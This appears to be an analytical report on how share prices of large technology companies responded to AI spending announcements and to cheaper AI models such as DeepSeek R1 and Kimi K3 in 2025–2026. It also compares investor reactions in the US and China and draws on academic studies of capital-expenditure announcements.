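The enthusiasm probably peaked in the summer of 2025. Meta's shares closed at a record on 31 July after what The Star's *US stocks stall as early enthusiasm ebbs* (2025) describes as AI-driven growth in its advertising business. Microsoft rose about 4%, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Can't Hold Meta, Microsoft Gains*, and was briefly worth more than $4 trillion. But Nvidia and Broadcom, which sell chips to both companies, fell 0.8% and 2.9%, and the main index of chipmakers fell 3.1%, its largest drop since April.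 Investors excited mainly about more data centres would have had reason to buy the suppliers too. Other news also affects chip shares, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that Meta's advertising sales mattered more to investors that day than its budget.

Oracle's shares had the biggest jump, rising 36% on 10 September 2025 after it reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Its quarterly revenue had slightly missed forecasts, and it raised its capex plan for the year by $10 billion, but investors evidently cared more about the contracts. Much of the contracted revenue reportedly came from a single customer, OpenAI, which was losing money.

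In December Oracle raised the same year's spending plan by another $15 billion and missed revenue forecasts again. Its shares fell 10.8%, closing below their level before the September jump. The following June, Oracle reported contracted revenue of $638 billion, more than analysts expected, and said net capex could reach $90–95 billion in its next financial year. Its shares fell again, largely because of concern about the spending plans, according to *AI Capex* (Hagan, 2026). Oracle has to build the data centres before most of the contracted money arrives, and it will receive that money only if its customers can pay.

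Meta's 11.3% share price fall in October 2025 is another sign that the agreement was already weakening. The company had beaten revenue forecasts, but it told investors that capex would grow notably faster in 2026. It also reported a tax charge of about $16 billion that evening, which makes the fall harder to interpret, although most investors would have treated the charge as a one-off.

### The split of early 2026

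Meta and Microsoft both reported heavier spending on 29 January 2026, but their shares moved in opposite directions. Meta forecast that it would spend up to nearly twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, and its shares rose about 10%. Microsoft's shares fell about 10%, their worst day in six years, which a market note from Interactive Brokers attributed to the company's $37.5 billion of capex that quarter. A week later, Alphabet's shares fell about 8% during the day on a plan to roughly double its capex, then recovered by the close, according to Invezz's *Inside Big Tech's $700B AI spend in 2026* (2026). Amazon's shares closed down 5.5% after it announced $200 billion of spending.

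Bisnow's *Why Wall Street Is Punishing Amazon, But Not Google* (2026) attributes the split to differences in cloud growth. Google Cloud was growing at 48% and speeding up, while Azure's growth had slowed by a percentage point to 39% and AWS was growing at 24%. Jeffrey Favuzza, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said the warning sign was a huge jump in capex without a matching surprise in revenue.

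A smaller business can grow faster while adding less revenue, as Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, pointed out at the time. AWS was taking in $142 billion a year, so 24% growth had added about $27 billion to its yearly sales. Google Cloud had taken in $17.7 billion in the quarter, or about $71 billion a year, so 48% growth had added only about $23 billion. Amazon was planning to raise its capex by roughly $70 billion and Alphabet by almost $90 billion. By this comparison, Amazon was getting at least as much new revenue for each extra dollar of capex, although neither company spends all its capex on its cloud business. Investors may have had good reasons to prefer Alphabet, such as its own AI chips or its Gemini models. But if they were reacting to the headline growth rate, they were using a poor measure of what the spending earned.

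Microsoft said Azure would have grown faster if it had chosen to give more of its new computing capacity to outside customers and less to its own teams. This suggests that judging AI budgets by visible revenue can favor renting out compute over using it for research, because only rented compute adds to revenue in the next quarterly report.

Meta doesn't fit the cloud explanation well, because it used its data centres mainly for its own products. Investors had to judge the return on its AI spending from growth in its advertising sales, which gives them less evidence. That may be why its shares have swung so much. In April Alphabet and Meta again reported on the same evening, and both beat forecasts for revenue and profit, according to Sherwood News' *A tale of two capex increases* (2026). Both also raised their capex forecasts. The next day Alphabet gained more than $300 billion in market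 value and Meta lost about $175 billion, according to BeInCrypto's *How US Stock Markets Rewarded Google But Punished Meta After Q1 Earnings* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Shares Plunge on Rising Concern About AI Spending Spree* (2026) called the drop Meta's biggest in six months.

Ordinary earnings news can't easily account for this difference, since Meta had beaten revenue forecasts by more than Alphabet had. Meta's increase was twice the size of Alphabet's, $10 billion against $5 billion, but that difference is small compared with the $475 billion gap between the market reactions. Alphabet could point to cloud customers, while Meta had nothing similar. Alphabet's cloud backlog, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, rose from $240 billion in February to $460 billion in April.

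### July 2026

Alphabet's next report looked even better on revenue, with cloud sales up 82% and total revenue of $119.8 billion, 2.2% above forecasts (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). Yet its shares fell 7.1% on 23 July. The company had raised the top of its capex range from $190 billion to $205 billion, and its free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public in 2004.

Alphabet's profit was $112 billion, but Roytburg (2026), in *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it's never done*, notes that 69% of it came from paper gains on the company's stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. Investors ignored those gains and focused more on cash, where the news was bad. Semafor's *Alphabet's free cash flow turns negative* (2026) reported that the company had bought back none of its shares for two quarters in a row and was about to sell $40 billion of new ones.

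Wittenstein and Vlastelica read the fall as the end of the tacit agreement. Jason Lemire, chief investment officer at Bold Wealth Partners, told them that investors used to think "the more the better" about capex and now thought the reverse. But results from the other large companies a week later were more mixed than that:

- Microsoft rose 15.5% on 30 July, its best day in nearly 18 years, and gained $450 billion in value, according to CommBank's *Wall St ends sharply higher, lifted by Microsoft gains* (2026). Choe (2026), in *Microsoft's best day in markets since 2008*, credits strong profits and Azure growth, and perhaps also the absence of a big increase in planned spending.
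- Meta fell 8% the same day. It narrowly beat revenue forecasts but missed on profit, and it raised the bottom of its capex range. Its free cash flow had dropped 91% and its revenue outlook was weak, according to Tolomia (2026), in *The AI trade split Big Tech in half*.
- Amazon rose 15.3% on 31 July. Its profit had more than tripled, and analysts thought this could mean that its AI investments were starting to pay off, as Choe (2026) reported in *Stocks finish wild month with Amazon rising, Apple sinking*. It had also raised its capex forecast by $20 billion.

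Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion. Hagan explains that the company had changed its accounts to assume that data centres last 25 years instead of 15. This probably lowered the forecast through leases. A long lease on a building counts as a purchase if it covers most of the building's useful life, and Microsoft includes such leases in capex. If the building is assumed to last longer, more leases count as ordinary rent, so Microsoft could report $15 billion less capex without building any less.

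Microsoft and Amazon both reported better profits than expected and faster cloud growth, and their shares rose by almost the same amount, even though Microsoft kept its real spending plans roughly unchanged and Amazon added $20 billion to its own. If investors had wanted lower capex above all, Amazon's shares should have done noticeably worse. Microsoft's shares also had more room to recover, since they had fallen 21% earlier in the year while Amazon's were flat.

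Amazon's and Alphabet's shares moved in opposite directions, which is harder to explain because both companies raised their budgets, had negative free cash flow that quarter and reported faster cloud growth. Expectations may explain part of the difference. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that at nearly $400 earlier in the year, Alphabet's shares had been priced as if it were the only winner in AI, and that about $320 was more reasonable. He cut his price target but thought investors were overreacting. Alphabet also reported during a sell-off. Chip shares had fallen heavily that month but had begun to rebound by the time Amazon reported.

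### How big a change of mind was it?

Alphabet's market value fell by $294 billion on 23 July, from $4.183 trillion to $3.889 trillion, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Lost $294 Billion in One Brutal Day*. The company had raised its spending guidance by $15 billion. The fall was nearly 20 times the $15 billion Alphabet would lose if the added spending earned nothing.

Some of the loss had nothing to do with Alphabet's own plans, since an index of the seven largest technology companies fell 4.8% that day. Subtracting that fall leaves a loss of 2.3%, or about $96 billion, which is more than six times the increase in guidance. This understates the loss specific to Alphabet, because the company is part of the index and its own fall helped to lower it.

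So investors must have been reassessing more than one year's spending. Suppose they had decided that each dollar Alphabet spends on data centres creates only 75 cents of value. To lose $294 billion at that rate, the company would have to spend about $1.2 trillion, or nearly six years of capex at $205 billion a year. Investors had some reason to look that far ahead, because Alphabet's filing that week listed more than $800 billion of purchase commitments and other obligations, including about $51 billion of support for other companies' data centres.

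Alphabet's warning of significantly higher capex in 2027, a popular explanation for the fall, repeated what its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, had told analysts in April (Fortune, 2026). The shares jumped the day after she spoke. The negative free cash flow, however, was new. It doesn't by itself make a company less valuable, because a good investment is still good if it is paid for with borrowed money. But it does mean that Alphabet will need outside money to carry out its plans, and investors may have taken the size of the shortfall as a sign that the returns were further away than they had thought.

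### October 2026

The July pattern partly repeated three months later, with weaker revenue. Meta's shares fell 7% on 22 October despite good results. Besides the news described earlier, the company put off giving guidance for 2027 and said it expected to "continue investing aggressively", according to Phillips.

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since they began trading, according to Fortune's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The company lost about $500 billion of market value, the second-largest one-day loss by any company, according to Morningstar's *Tech Down as Alphabet Slides* (2026). The fall left it worth roughly $3.5 trillion, down from more than $4.5 trillion after its April results.

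Cloud revenue had more than doubled, but Google's search business grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%, after growing 17% and 19% in the previous two quarters. Chittum cites concern that AI answers were taking revenue from search, Alphabet's largest source of revenue. If that concern drove the share price down, investors were marking down the business that pays for much of the spending and may not have changed their view of the spending itself. The two are hard to separate, because Alphabet has to raise elsewhere any money that search fails to earn.

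Microsoft's shares slipped that day even though it had beaten forecasts and Azure had grown 48%. Amazon reported that evening that AWS sales were up 39.3%, the fastest growth in nearly five years, but total revenue fell short of expectations, the sales outlook was cautious and free cash flow over the past twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Jassy kept the $220 billion budget and predicted that AWS sales would rise 40% in each of the next two years. Amazon's shares fell 7% after hours.

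The whole market fell the next day, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 2.9%. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to worry about AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Microsoft was the only one of the five big spenders he counts that still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

### Larger samples

The 21 share-price reactions that made the news are a poor sample, because the press rarely covers days when a budget rose and the shares barely moved. Economists have studied capital spending announcements more systematically, but mostly in other industries and decades.

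The standard reference is McConnell and Muscarella's *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1985). They collected 658 announcements of company-wide capex budgets from newspaper indexes for 1975 to 1981. They counted a budget as an increase if it was above the previous year's or an earlier figure for the same year, then measured share returns over two days.

| Industrial companies, 1975–81 | Announcements | Average two-day return |
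|---|---|---|
| All budget increases | 427 | +1.21% |
| Increases to a budget already announced for the year | 73 | +1.19% |
| All budget cuts | 120 | −1.52% |
| Increases, with no other company news | 273 | +1.30% |
| Cuts, with no other company news | 76 | −1.75% |

An ordinary two-day return for these companies was about 0.2%, so the average spending increase added roughly one percentage point. The last two rows matter most for the AI debate. More than a third of the industrial announcements came with other news, such as earnings, but the results barely changed when McConnell and Muscarella excluded them. Excluding such announcements for hyperscalers would leave hardly any to study.

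The study also used utilities as a check. Regulators set the prices of electricity, gas and telephone companies so that they earn about their cost of capital, which means a bigger budget should neither add nor destroy value. The 83 budget increases by utilities had no measurable effect on their shares. The reaction to an industrial company's budget therefore seems to reflect whether investors expected the extra investment to earn more than its cost of capital. That reaction was usually favourable, except for the oil exploration budgets that Jensen discussed.

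Later studies mostly agree. Shenoy and Vafeas, in *An empirical investigation of capital expenditure announcements*, found that share prices tend to move in the same direction as the budget. They found only weak support for Jensen's idea that investors react badly to spending by cash-rich companies, and could not rule out that investors were treating a bigger budget as a signal of strength. Brailsford and Yeoh (2004) caution that news about investment is "context specific". All of these studies are biased because companies are more likely to publicise plans they expect investors to like.

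*AI capex guidance and stock returns* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, is the closest thing to a test on today's hyperscalers. It covers five very large American technology companies from 2019 to 2025. It classifies each earnings announcement by hand, based on whether capex guidance rose, fell, or was flat or unclear, and whether managers described the spending as AI. It then calculates abnormal returns, controlling for how far earnings beat or missed forecasts.

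Companies that cut guidance had higher abnormal returns than those whose guidance was flat or unclear. Guidance increases and AI labels had no robust effect. The thesis splits each two-day return into a part that matches analysts' changes to their profit forecasts and a remainder. The link between cuts and higher returns was mostly in the remainder, so investors seem to have paid more for the same expected profits, perhaps because they saw less risk of overbuilding.

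That is nearly the opposite of what McConnell and Muscarella found, but the thesis is weak evidence. Five companies reporting quarterly for seven years make at most 140 announcements, more than half of them from before ChatGPT, and cuts are rare. If Meta is among the five, its widely praised cuts in 2023 could account for much of the result. The finding on increases is also weaker than it sounds. If 60 announcements raised guidance, 60 left it unchanged, and abnormal returns around earnings had a standard deviation of 6%, the difference between the two groups would have to exceed about two percentage points to be statistically significant. An effect of one point, as in the 1970s, could easily go undetected.

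### A reward for spending, or for revenue?

Recent share-price moves don't suggest that investors simply reward higher AI spending. In the ten 2026 cases in the table where companies raised their budgets, shares rose clearly in three, hardly moved in one and fell in six. The Aalto thesis also found no reward for increases, though it may be weak evidence.

The idea that investors reward spending when it comes with visible revenue fits the evidence much better. It accounts for Oracle's jump in 2025, the gaps between Alphabet and Amazon in February 2026 and between Alphabet and Meta in April, and Amazon's rise in July. All four of the big rises in 2026 came with strong sales or profits. But shares usually rise after good results whatever a company spends. It is more telling that Meta's shares fell in April and Alphabet's fell in July despite good results, because this shows that investors weren't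 ignoring the budgets.

Those two cases also show the limits of the revenue explanation. Google Cloud's growth rate rose from 48% to 63%, 82% and then more than 100% over four reports, but Alphabet's shares responded much worse to the last two reports than to the first two. Slower search growth helps explain the response in October but not in July, when total revenue beat forecasts. Strong revenue seems to have been necessary for a big share price rise in 2026, but since July it hasn't been enough to prevent a fall. The most likely reason is that investors now also consider where the cash will come from, though not consistently, since Amazon's shares jumped 15% despite its negative free cash flow.

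## Do investors reward cheaper AI?

In 2026 investors punished several companies for raising their budgets, but that is different from rewarding efficiency, which is the AI capability or revenue a company obtains per dollar or per unit of computing power. Two Chinese models help show how investors respond to efficiency. DeepSeek, a lab affiliated with a hedge fund, released R1 in January 2025, and the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), compares how share prices moved around each release. Apple, which has spent very little on data centres, is a third case.

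### What was new about each model

R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. On maths and science tests it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek charged outside developers $0.55 per million tokens (chunks of text, often part of a word) of input and $2.19 per million of output. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Even its general-purpose GPT-4o cost about 4.5 times as much as R1. R1's low price was believable evidence of what it cost to run, because any company could rent chips and sell access to it, and competition would keep the price close to that cost.

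DeepSeek also reported very low training costs of $5.6 million for the base model and, in a later paper, $294,000 for the reinforcement learning stage that taught the model to reason. Stanford's AI Index estimated the cost of training compute at $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But the $5.6 million covered only the final training run. It left out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes, so it is a poor guide to what a lab must spend to develop such a model. Most of the figures for DeepSeek's costs came from the company itself, and later analyses questioned them.

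Investors were slow to react. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure on 27 December 2024 and released R1 on 20 January, but Nvidia's shares collapsed only on 27 January, when the company lost about $590 billion of market value. By that day the DeepSeek app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). The event window therefore covers when investors noticed the news, a month after part of it became public.

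Kimi K3 also came close to the best models, ranking third on an index that combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. But Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a little over half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to answer. Running the whole index cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2, a somewhat weaker model from the Chinese lab Zhipu. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared. He concludes that R1 was news about how cheaply companies could make AI, while K3 was news that one more company could supply it at roughly the going price.

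Press reports at the time of K3's release described it as cheap. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) repeated the company's claim that K3 rivalled top American models "at a fraction of the cost". InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, linked a weekly fall of about 10% in an index of chipmakers to fears that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for computing power. Some investors probably sold because of these fears, whether or not they were right about K3's costs.

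### Who lost each time

Taboga measures returns from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last, so the January figures cover one trading day and the July figures cover two. He doesn't adjust them for overall market movements.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 Jan 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chipmakers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
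| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |

The two American indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost. In 2025 suppliers of computing power lost the most, and Nvidia did 14 percentage points worse than the Nasdaq 100. In July 2026 Nvidia did only 1.5 points worse, which may mean nothing because its shares usually move more than the index.

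The biggest losers in 2026 were Zhipu and MiniMax, which sell models and have little other business. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also run large AI labs, but they can make money from models through their shops, apps, cloud services and phones, and their shares barely fell or rose. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private, fell 5.0% and 1.8% on cryptocurrency exchanges, but few people trade them and their prices are only a rough guide.

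GLM-5.2 was much cheaper to run than K3, so Zhipu's investors were reacting to a better rival, not a cheaper one. In the commentary *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* ("Zhipu plunges, and Kimi is only the fuse"), 张 (2026) adds that customers could now run a stronger model themselves instead of paying Zhipu. 张 also points to Zhipu's finances. By the end of June, the company had used more than 93% of the money from its January share listing. In July it raised a net HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares at HK$1,588 each. The shares closed at HK$1,107 on 17 July.

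Part of Zhipu's 35.1% fall came before Moonshot released K3, so it wasn't a response to the release unless word had already got out. K3 came out in the early hours of 17 July in China, and Zhipu's shares fell 28.5% that day, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). The window also includes 16 July, when the shares must have fallen about 9%. It leaves out a further fall of 19.6% on 20 July.

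Taboga warns that both windows contain other news. Companies were reporting earnings both times, and in July 2026 investors were already revaluing chip shares while the war between the United States and Iran flared up again. Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported that the SOX index lost 17% in the first three and a half weeks of July, so the fall around K3's release was part of a longer decline. Other news could also have hidden part of the releases' effect, so Taboga doesn't treat the falls as upper limits on that effect.

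### Why some chip buyers escaped

A more efficient method hurts companies that sell computing power, at least at first, but it can help those that buy it. Suppose Harrow Cloud, the invented company from earlier, plans to buy $60 billion of servers, and a new method lets it serve the same customers with $40 billion. Its suppliers lose $20 billion of sales. Harrow saves $20 billion if it can keep its own prices where they are. If its rivals also adopt the method and cut their prices, the saving goes to customers. Harrow may also earn less rent on the servers it already owns.

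Meta stood to keep more of the saving than most, because it had little income from renting out computing power to lose and DeepSeek's licence let others reuse R1 freely. Its shares rose 1.9% on a day when the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.0%. Amazon and Microsoft also did better than the index. Alphabet did worse, perhaps because it sold models that R1 undercut. Microsoft had a similar problem through its stake in OpenAI. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days of R1's success.

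After K3, Meta's shares fell 5.2% and Amazon's fell 3.0%. Both should have held up again if investors had seen K3 as another fall in the cost of AI, so the declines support Taboga's view that investors took K3 as different news.

### The rebound argument

Cheaper AI can increase total demand for computing power, and therefore for chips, if the lower price leads people to use much more AI. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect. When total use of computing power ends up higher than before, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who described it for coal.

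Suppose an AI company handles 100 tasks a day for $4 each, and each task takes one unit of compute. A new method cuts that to a quarter of a unit. If compute is the company's only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to $1. The effect on use depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the elasticity is e, use is multiplied by 4^e and total compute by 4^(e−1).

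| Elasticity | Tasks a day at $1 | Units of compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 | 400 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 800 | 200 |

So compute use rises only if the elasticity is above 1. At exactly 1, customers spend the same total on AI whatever its price, and the efficiency gain doesn't change demand for compute.

Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the argument can fail for several reasons:

- Compute may be only part of the price. If it accounts for $2 of the $4, the new method lowers the price to $2.50, use rises to about 202 tasks, and the company needs only 51 units of compute.
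- The company may keep the saving as profit. If the price stays at $4, use doesn't change and compute falls by three quarters.
- Customers may take years to respond. If use only doubles in the first year, the company needs half the compute it already owns and has no reason to buy more chips that year, even if it will need twice as many later.
- The extra demand may go to other suppliers. Taboga mentions that Chinese makers of AI chips could become serious competitors.

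Demand for chips kept growing after R1. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to different models, use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models (those with private parameters) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew almost fortyfold, though their share of the traffic fell from 64% to 23%.

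Taboga describes this as an example of the Jevons paradox, but he doesn't estimate an elasticity, and his figures can't establish that lower prices caused the growth. Models improved a great deal over those eighteen months, and reasoning models and agents need more tokens per task, so use would probably have risen sharply even at constant prices. Nvidia's sales also depend on budgets that hyperscalers set based on the demand they expect. The figures do show that the slump in chip sales investors feared after R1 didn't happen.

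That doesn't prove investors were wrong to sell Nvidia. A 17% fall would be about right if they saw a one in three chance that cheaper methods would halve the company's future profits. American technology shares soon recovered, according to InternetUA, after OpenAI, Anthropic and others reassured shareholders by announcing investments worth many billions of dollars.

Nvidia's shares later fell for reasons other than news about efficiency. Its revenue more than doubled in the year to its third financial quarter of 2026, but its shares lost 26% in November up to the 28th (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation*, 2026). Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports a fall of 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, attributes the drop early in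 November to a board investigation into the chief executive, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation.

### Apple, the company that didn't build

Investors first marked Apple down for its caution on AI. Its shares fell 18% in the first half of 2025 amid complaints that it had no AI strategy, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Apple's Slow AI Pace Becomes a Strength* (2025). They rose more than 3% in the week Bloomberg reported that Apple might use Anthropic's or OpenAI's technology in Siri, Advisor Perspectives (2025) noted in July. But Apple had problems besides AI, and in March Fortune (2025) listed tariffs, a high valuation and revenue that had fallen in five of the previous nine quarters.

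Apple's recovery began a year before the July 2026 sell-off of companies spending heavily on AI. Its shares rose 35% between the end of June and early December 2025, against 10% for the S&P 500, while Meta's and Microsoft's fell. Apple's shares gained another 15% in July 2026, and the company was briefly worth $5 trillion on 29 July, according to *Apple hits $5tn by sitting out the AI spending race* (Dina, 2026).

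Apple has held on to those gains. *Apple Is the Only Magnificent Seven Stock Near a Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that its shares closed at a record on 13 November and four days later were up 29.4% for the year. The other six of the "Magnificent Seven", a nickname for the biggest American technology companies, were 9% to 35% below their own records. In early December Apple was worth about $5.04 trillion. *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (MacDailyNews, 2026) reports that in the financial year to September, Apple's capital spending fell from $12.7 billion to $9 billion, less than 2% of its revenue, and its free cash flow rose 38%.

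### Efficiency or low exposure?

A company can have low capex without being efficient. Apple relies partly on other companies' AI, and its research and development spending rose 32% to $45.8 billion. That spending covers new products as well as Apple's own models and chips. Apple doesn't report what its AI earns, so investors can't compare that with what it spends.

The timing suggests that investors were rewarding Apple for its low exposure to AI. Apple's capex was small in both 2025 and 2026, but investors disliked its caution in early 2025 and praised it by the end of that year. Their enthusiasm for AI spending changed much more than Apple's policy did. The Irish Times' *The magnificent one* (2026) calls Apple "a hedge against the AI trade", meaning a share that should hold up when AI shares fall. Such a share tends to lag while AI is in favour, as Apple did in early 2025.

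Apple also had a good year for reasons unrelated to its AI budget. Its earnings per share rose 20% in the financial year, which would account for about two thirds of the 29.4% rise in its share price. AppleInsider's *Apple shares hit record high after iPhone Duo and Siri AI reveal* (2026) credits the record share price in September to a new phone and a better Siri. Companies could also do well in 2026 while spending heavily. Amazon had the biggest capex budget, and by mid-November its shares were up 11.7%, second only to Apple's among the seven.

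Before 2026, investors may even have paid more for companies that used AI more heavily. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* scores large companies from 1 to 5 on how deeply they have built AI into their business, based on their annual filings from 2016 to 2025. All of the seven except Apple have had the top score since 2023. Among technology companies, higher scores went with a higher Tobin's q, which is market value divided by the book value of a company's assets. The paper doesn't claim that adoption raised valuations, and highly valued companies may find it easier to adopt AI. It also finds no link between adoption and capex, so its results don't show whether investors valued the spending.

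The two Chinese releases don't directly show whether investors reward efficiency either, because neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had listed shares. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock market listing that would value it at about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue, but K3's main selling point was its capability. The closest evidence of a reward for efficiency is Meta's gain in January 2025, but that was a single day's return during earnings season.

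Customers have rewarded low prices more clearly than investors have. Open-weight and other cheaper models took most of the growth on OpenRouter, and Taboga cites a startup called Lindy that moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But closed models still handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, at roughly six times the price of open ones, because many customers were also paying for reliability and to avoid switching.

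## Do investors in China, Japan and Europe respond differently?

In mid-May 2026, American investors seemed to be rewarding AI spending while investors in Chinese companies punished it. Alphabet's and Amazon's shares had gained at least 15% since the start of the year. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud company, had lost 6.7% in Hong Kong, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had lost 24%, according to Yu's Bloomberg report, *Alibaba, Tencent AI bets face ‘show me the profits’ scrutiny*. All four companies were spending heavily on AI. The contrast is much harder to find in the months before and after, and several factors besides national attitudes could explain it.

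### Alibaba and Tencent

| Date | Company | Spending news | Other news | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Feb 2025 | Alibaba | Three-year plan followed on the Monday | Revenue above forecasts | +14% |
| 16 May 2025 | Alibaba | – | Disappointing results | Biggest fall in over a month |
| 1 Sep 2025 | Alibaba | – | Surge in AI revenue | Over +19% |
| 24 Sep 2025 | Alibaba | Will exceed the three-year plan | New AI work, data centres abroad | +9.2% |
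| Mar 2026 | Tencent | More for AI, less for buybacks | Little detail on products | Lost about $43bn of value |
| Mar 2026 | Alibaba | Heavy spending to continue | Target of $100bn a year from cloud and AI | Lost about $23bn of value |
| 13 May 2026 | Alibaba | Will far exceed earlier target | Operating loss, cloud +38% | −4%, then +7.5% |
| 13 Aug 2026 | Tencent | 52.8bn yuan in the quarter, up 176% | Profit below forecasts | Opened down over 3% |
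| 19 Nov 2026 | Tencent | 81.4bn yuan in the quarter, up 527% | Operating profit −6%, cloud +35% | −6.8% |

The rise in Alibaba's share price in September 2025 is the best Chinese example of investors rewarding AI spending. *Alibaba's Stock Jumps After Chinese Tech Titan Shares AI Advances* (Chen, 2025) reports that the shares closed at HK$174, double their value at the start of the year. Earlier that day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had said the company would add to its plan to spend more than 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years. He expected worldwide investment in AI to reach about $4 trillion over five years and thought Alibaba had to keep up, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

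Wu promised more spending without giving a figure, and he also talked about products and new data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Earlier that month the shares had risen twice as much on news of AI revenue, according to *Alibaba gains $50 billion value after AI progress fuels rally* (Hsu and Ding, 2025). In February the big jump came on the Friday after Alibaba beat revenue forecasts (Fortune, 2025), and the company announced its three-year plan the following Monday. Investors in Alibaba, like those in the American companies, seem to have cared about revenue first.

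Investors in Chinese technology companies were also asking about returns well before 2026. *Alibaba’s letdown tempers the outlook for China’s tech revival* (Yang, Che and Ding, 2025) reports that in May 2025 analysts pressed Alibaba, Tencent and the retailer JD.com on how AI would make money, and that executives turned cautious when asked about actual revenue. Investors also worried about weak consumer spending and a price war in food delivery.

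The $66 billion loss in market value in March 2026 followed company updates that gave investors no clear idea of when AI would pay off. Fintech News Singapore, relaying Bloomberg, attributes about $43 billion of it to Tencent and $23 billion to Alibaba's American-listed shares. Yu also mentions that Tencent had announced plans to reduce its share buybacks. Alibaba aimed to increase its cloud and AI revenue fivefold to $100 billion in five years, which requires growth of about 38% a year. Citigroup analysts thought the company might need at least 40% to sustain its investment plans and that the market doubted it could achieve that.

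Two months later Alibaba reported cloud growth of 38% and its first operating loss since 2021. The results and the spending news came out separately that day, which makes it easier to tell how investors reacted to each. The shares fell by as much as 4% after the results. Then Wu told investors on the earnings call that the return on AI spending over three to five years was "extremely clear", and the shares climbed to a gain of 7.5%, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba bets on AI's future. Tencent is cashing in now*. He forecast that AI revenue would more than triple to 30 billion yuan by the end of the year. He also said Alibaba would probably spend "far, far" more than its earlier target, as Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026) reported. The shares rose as investors learned that the budget would probably be bigger, which is hard to reconcile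 with the idea that Chinese investors generally dislike AI spending.

Investor sentiment had worsened by the summer. According to TNW's *Chinese profits rose 25.7%*, Alibaba's shares fell after it reported higher revenue but much lower profit, which it blamed on the cost of AI. The company was also raising $10.2 billion for further AI spending. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the private bank Union Bancaire Privée, said that "strong numbers no longer work for tech".

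Tencent's share price fall in November was the clearest case of investors punishing AI spending. Operating profit had fallen for the first time in years, and Eastmoney's *腾讯控股绩后低开低走跌近6% 三季报资本开支激增527%* (2026) attributes that decline mainly to AI. Without Tencent's new AI products, operating profit would have grown 8%. The shares closed 6.8% lower on a day when the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index, lost 1.95%, according to RYT9's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นฮ่องกง*, a Thai market report. About five percentage points of the fall were therefore specific to Tencent, or somewhat more, since Tencent is a large part of the index. Its revenue growth had also missed forecasts.

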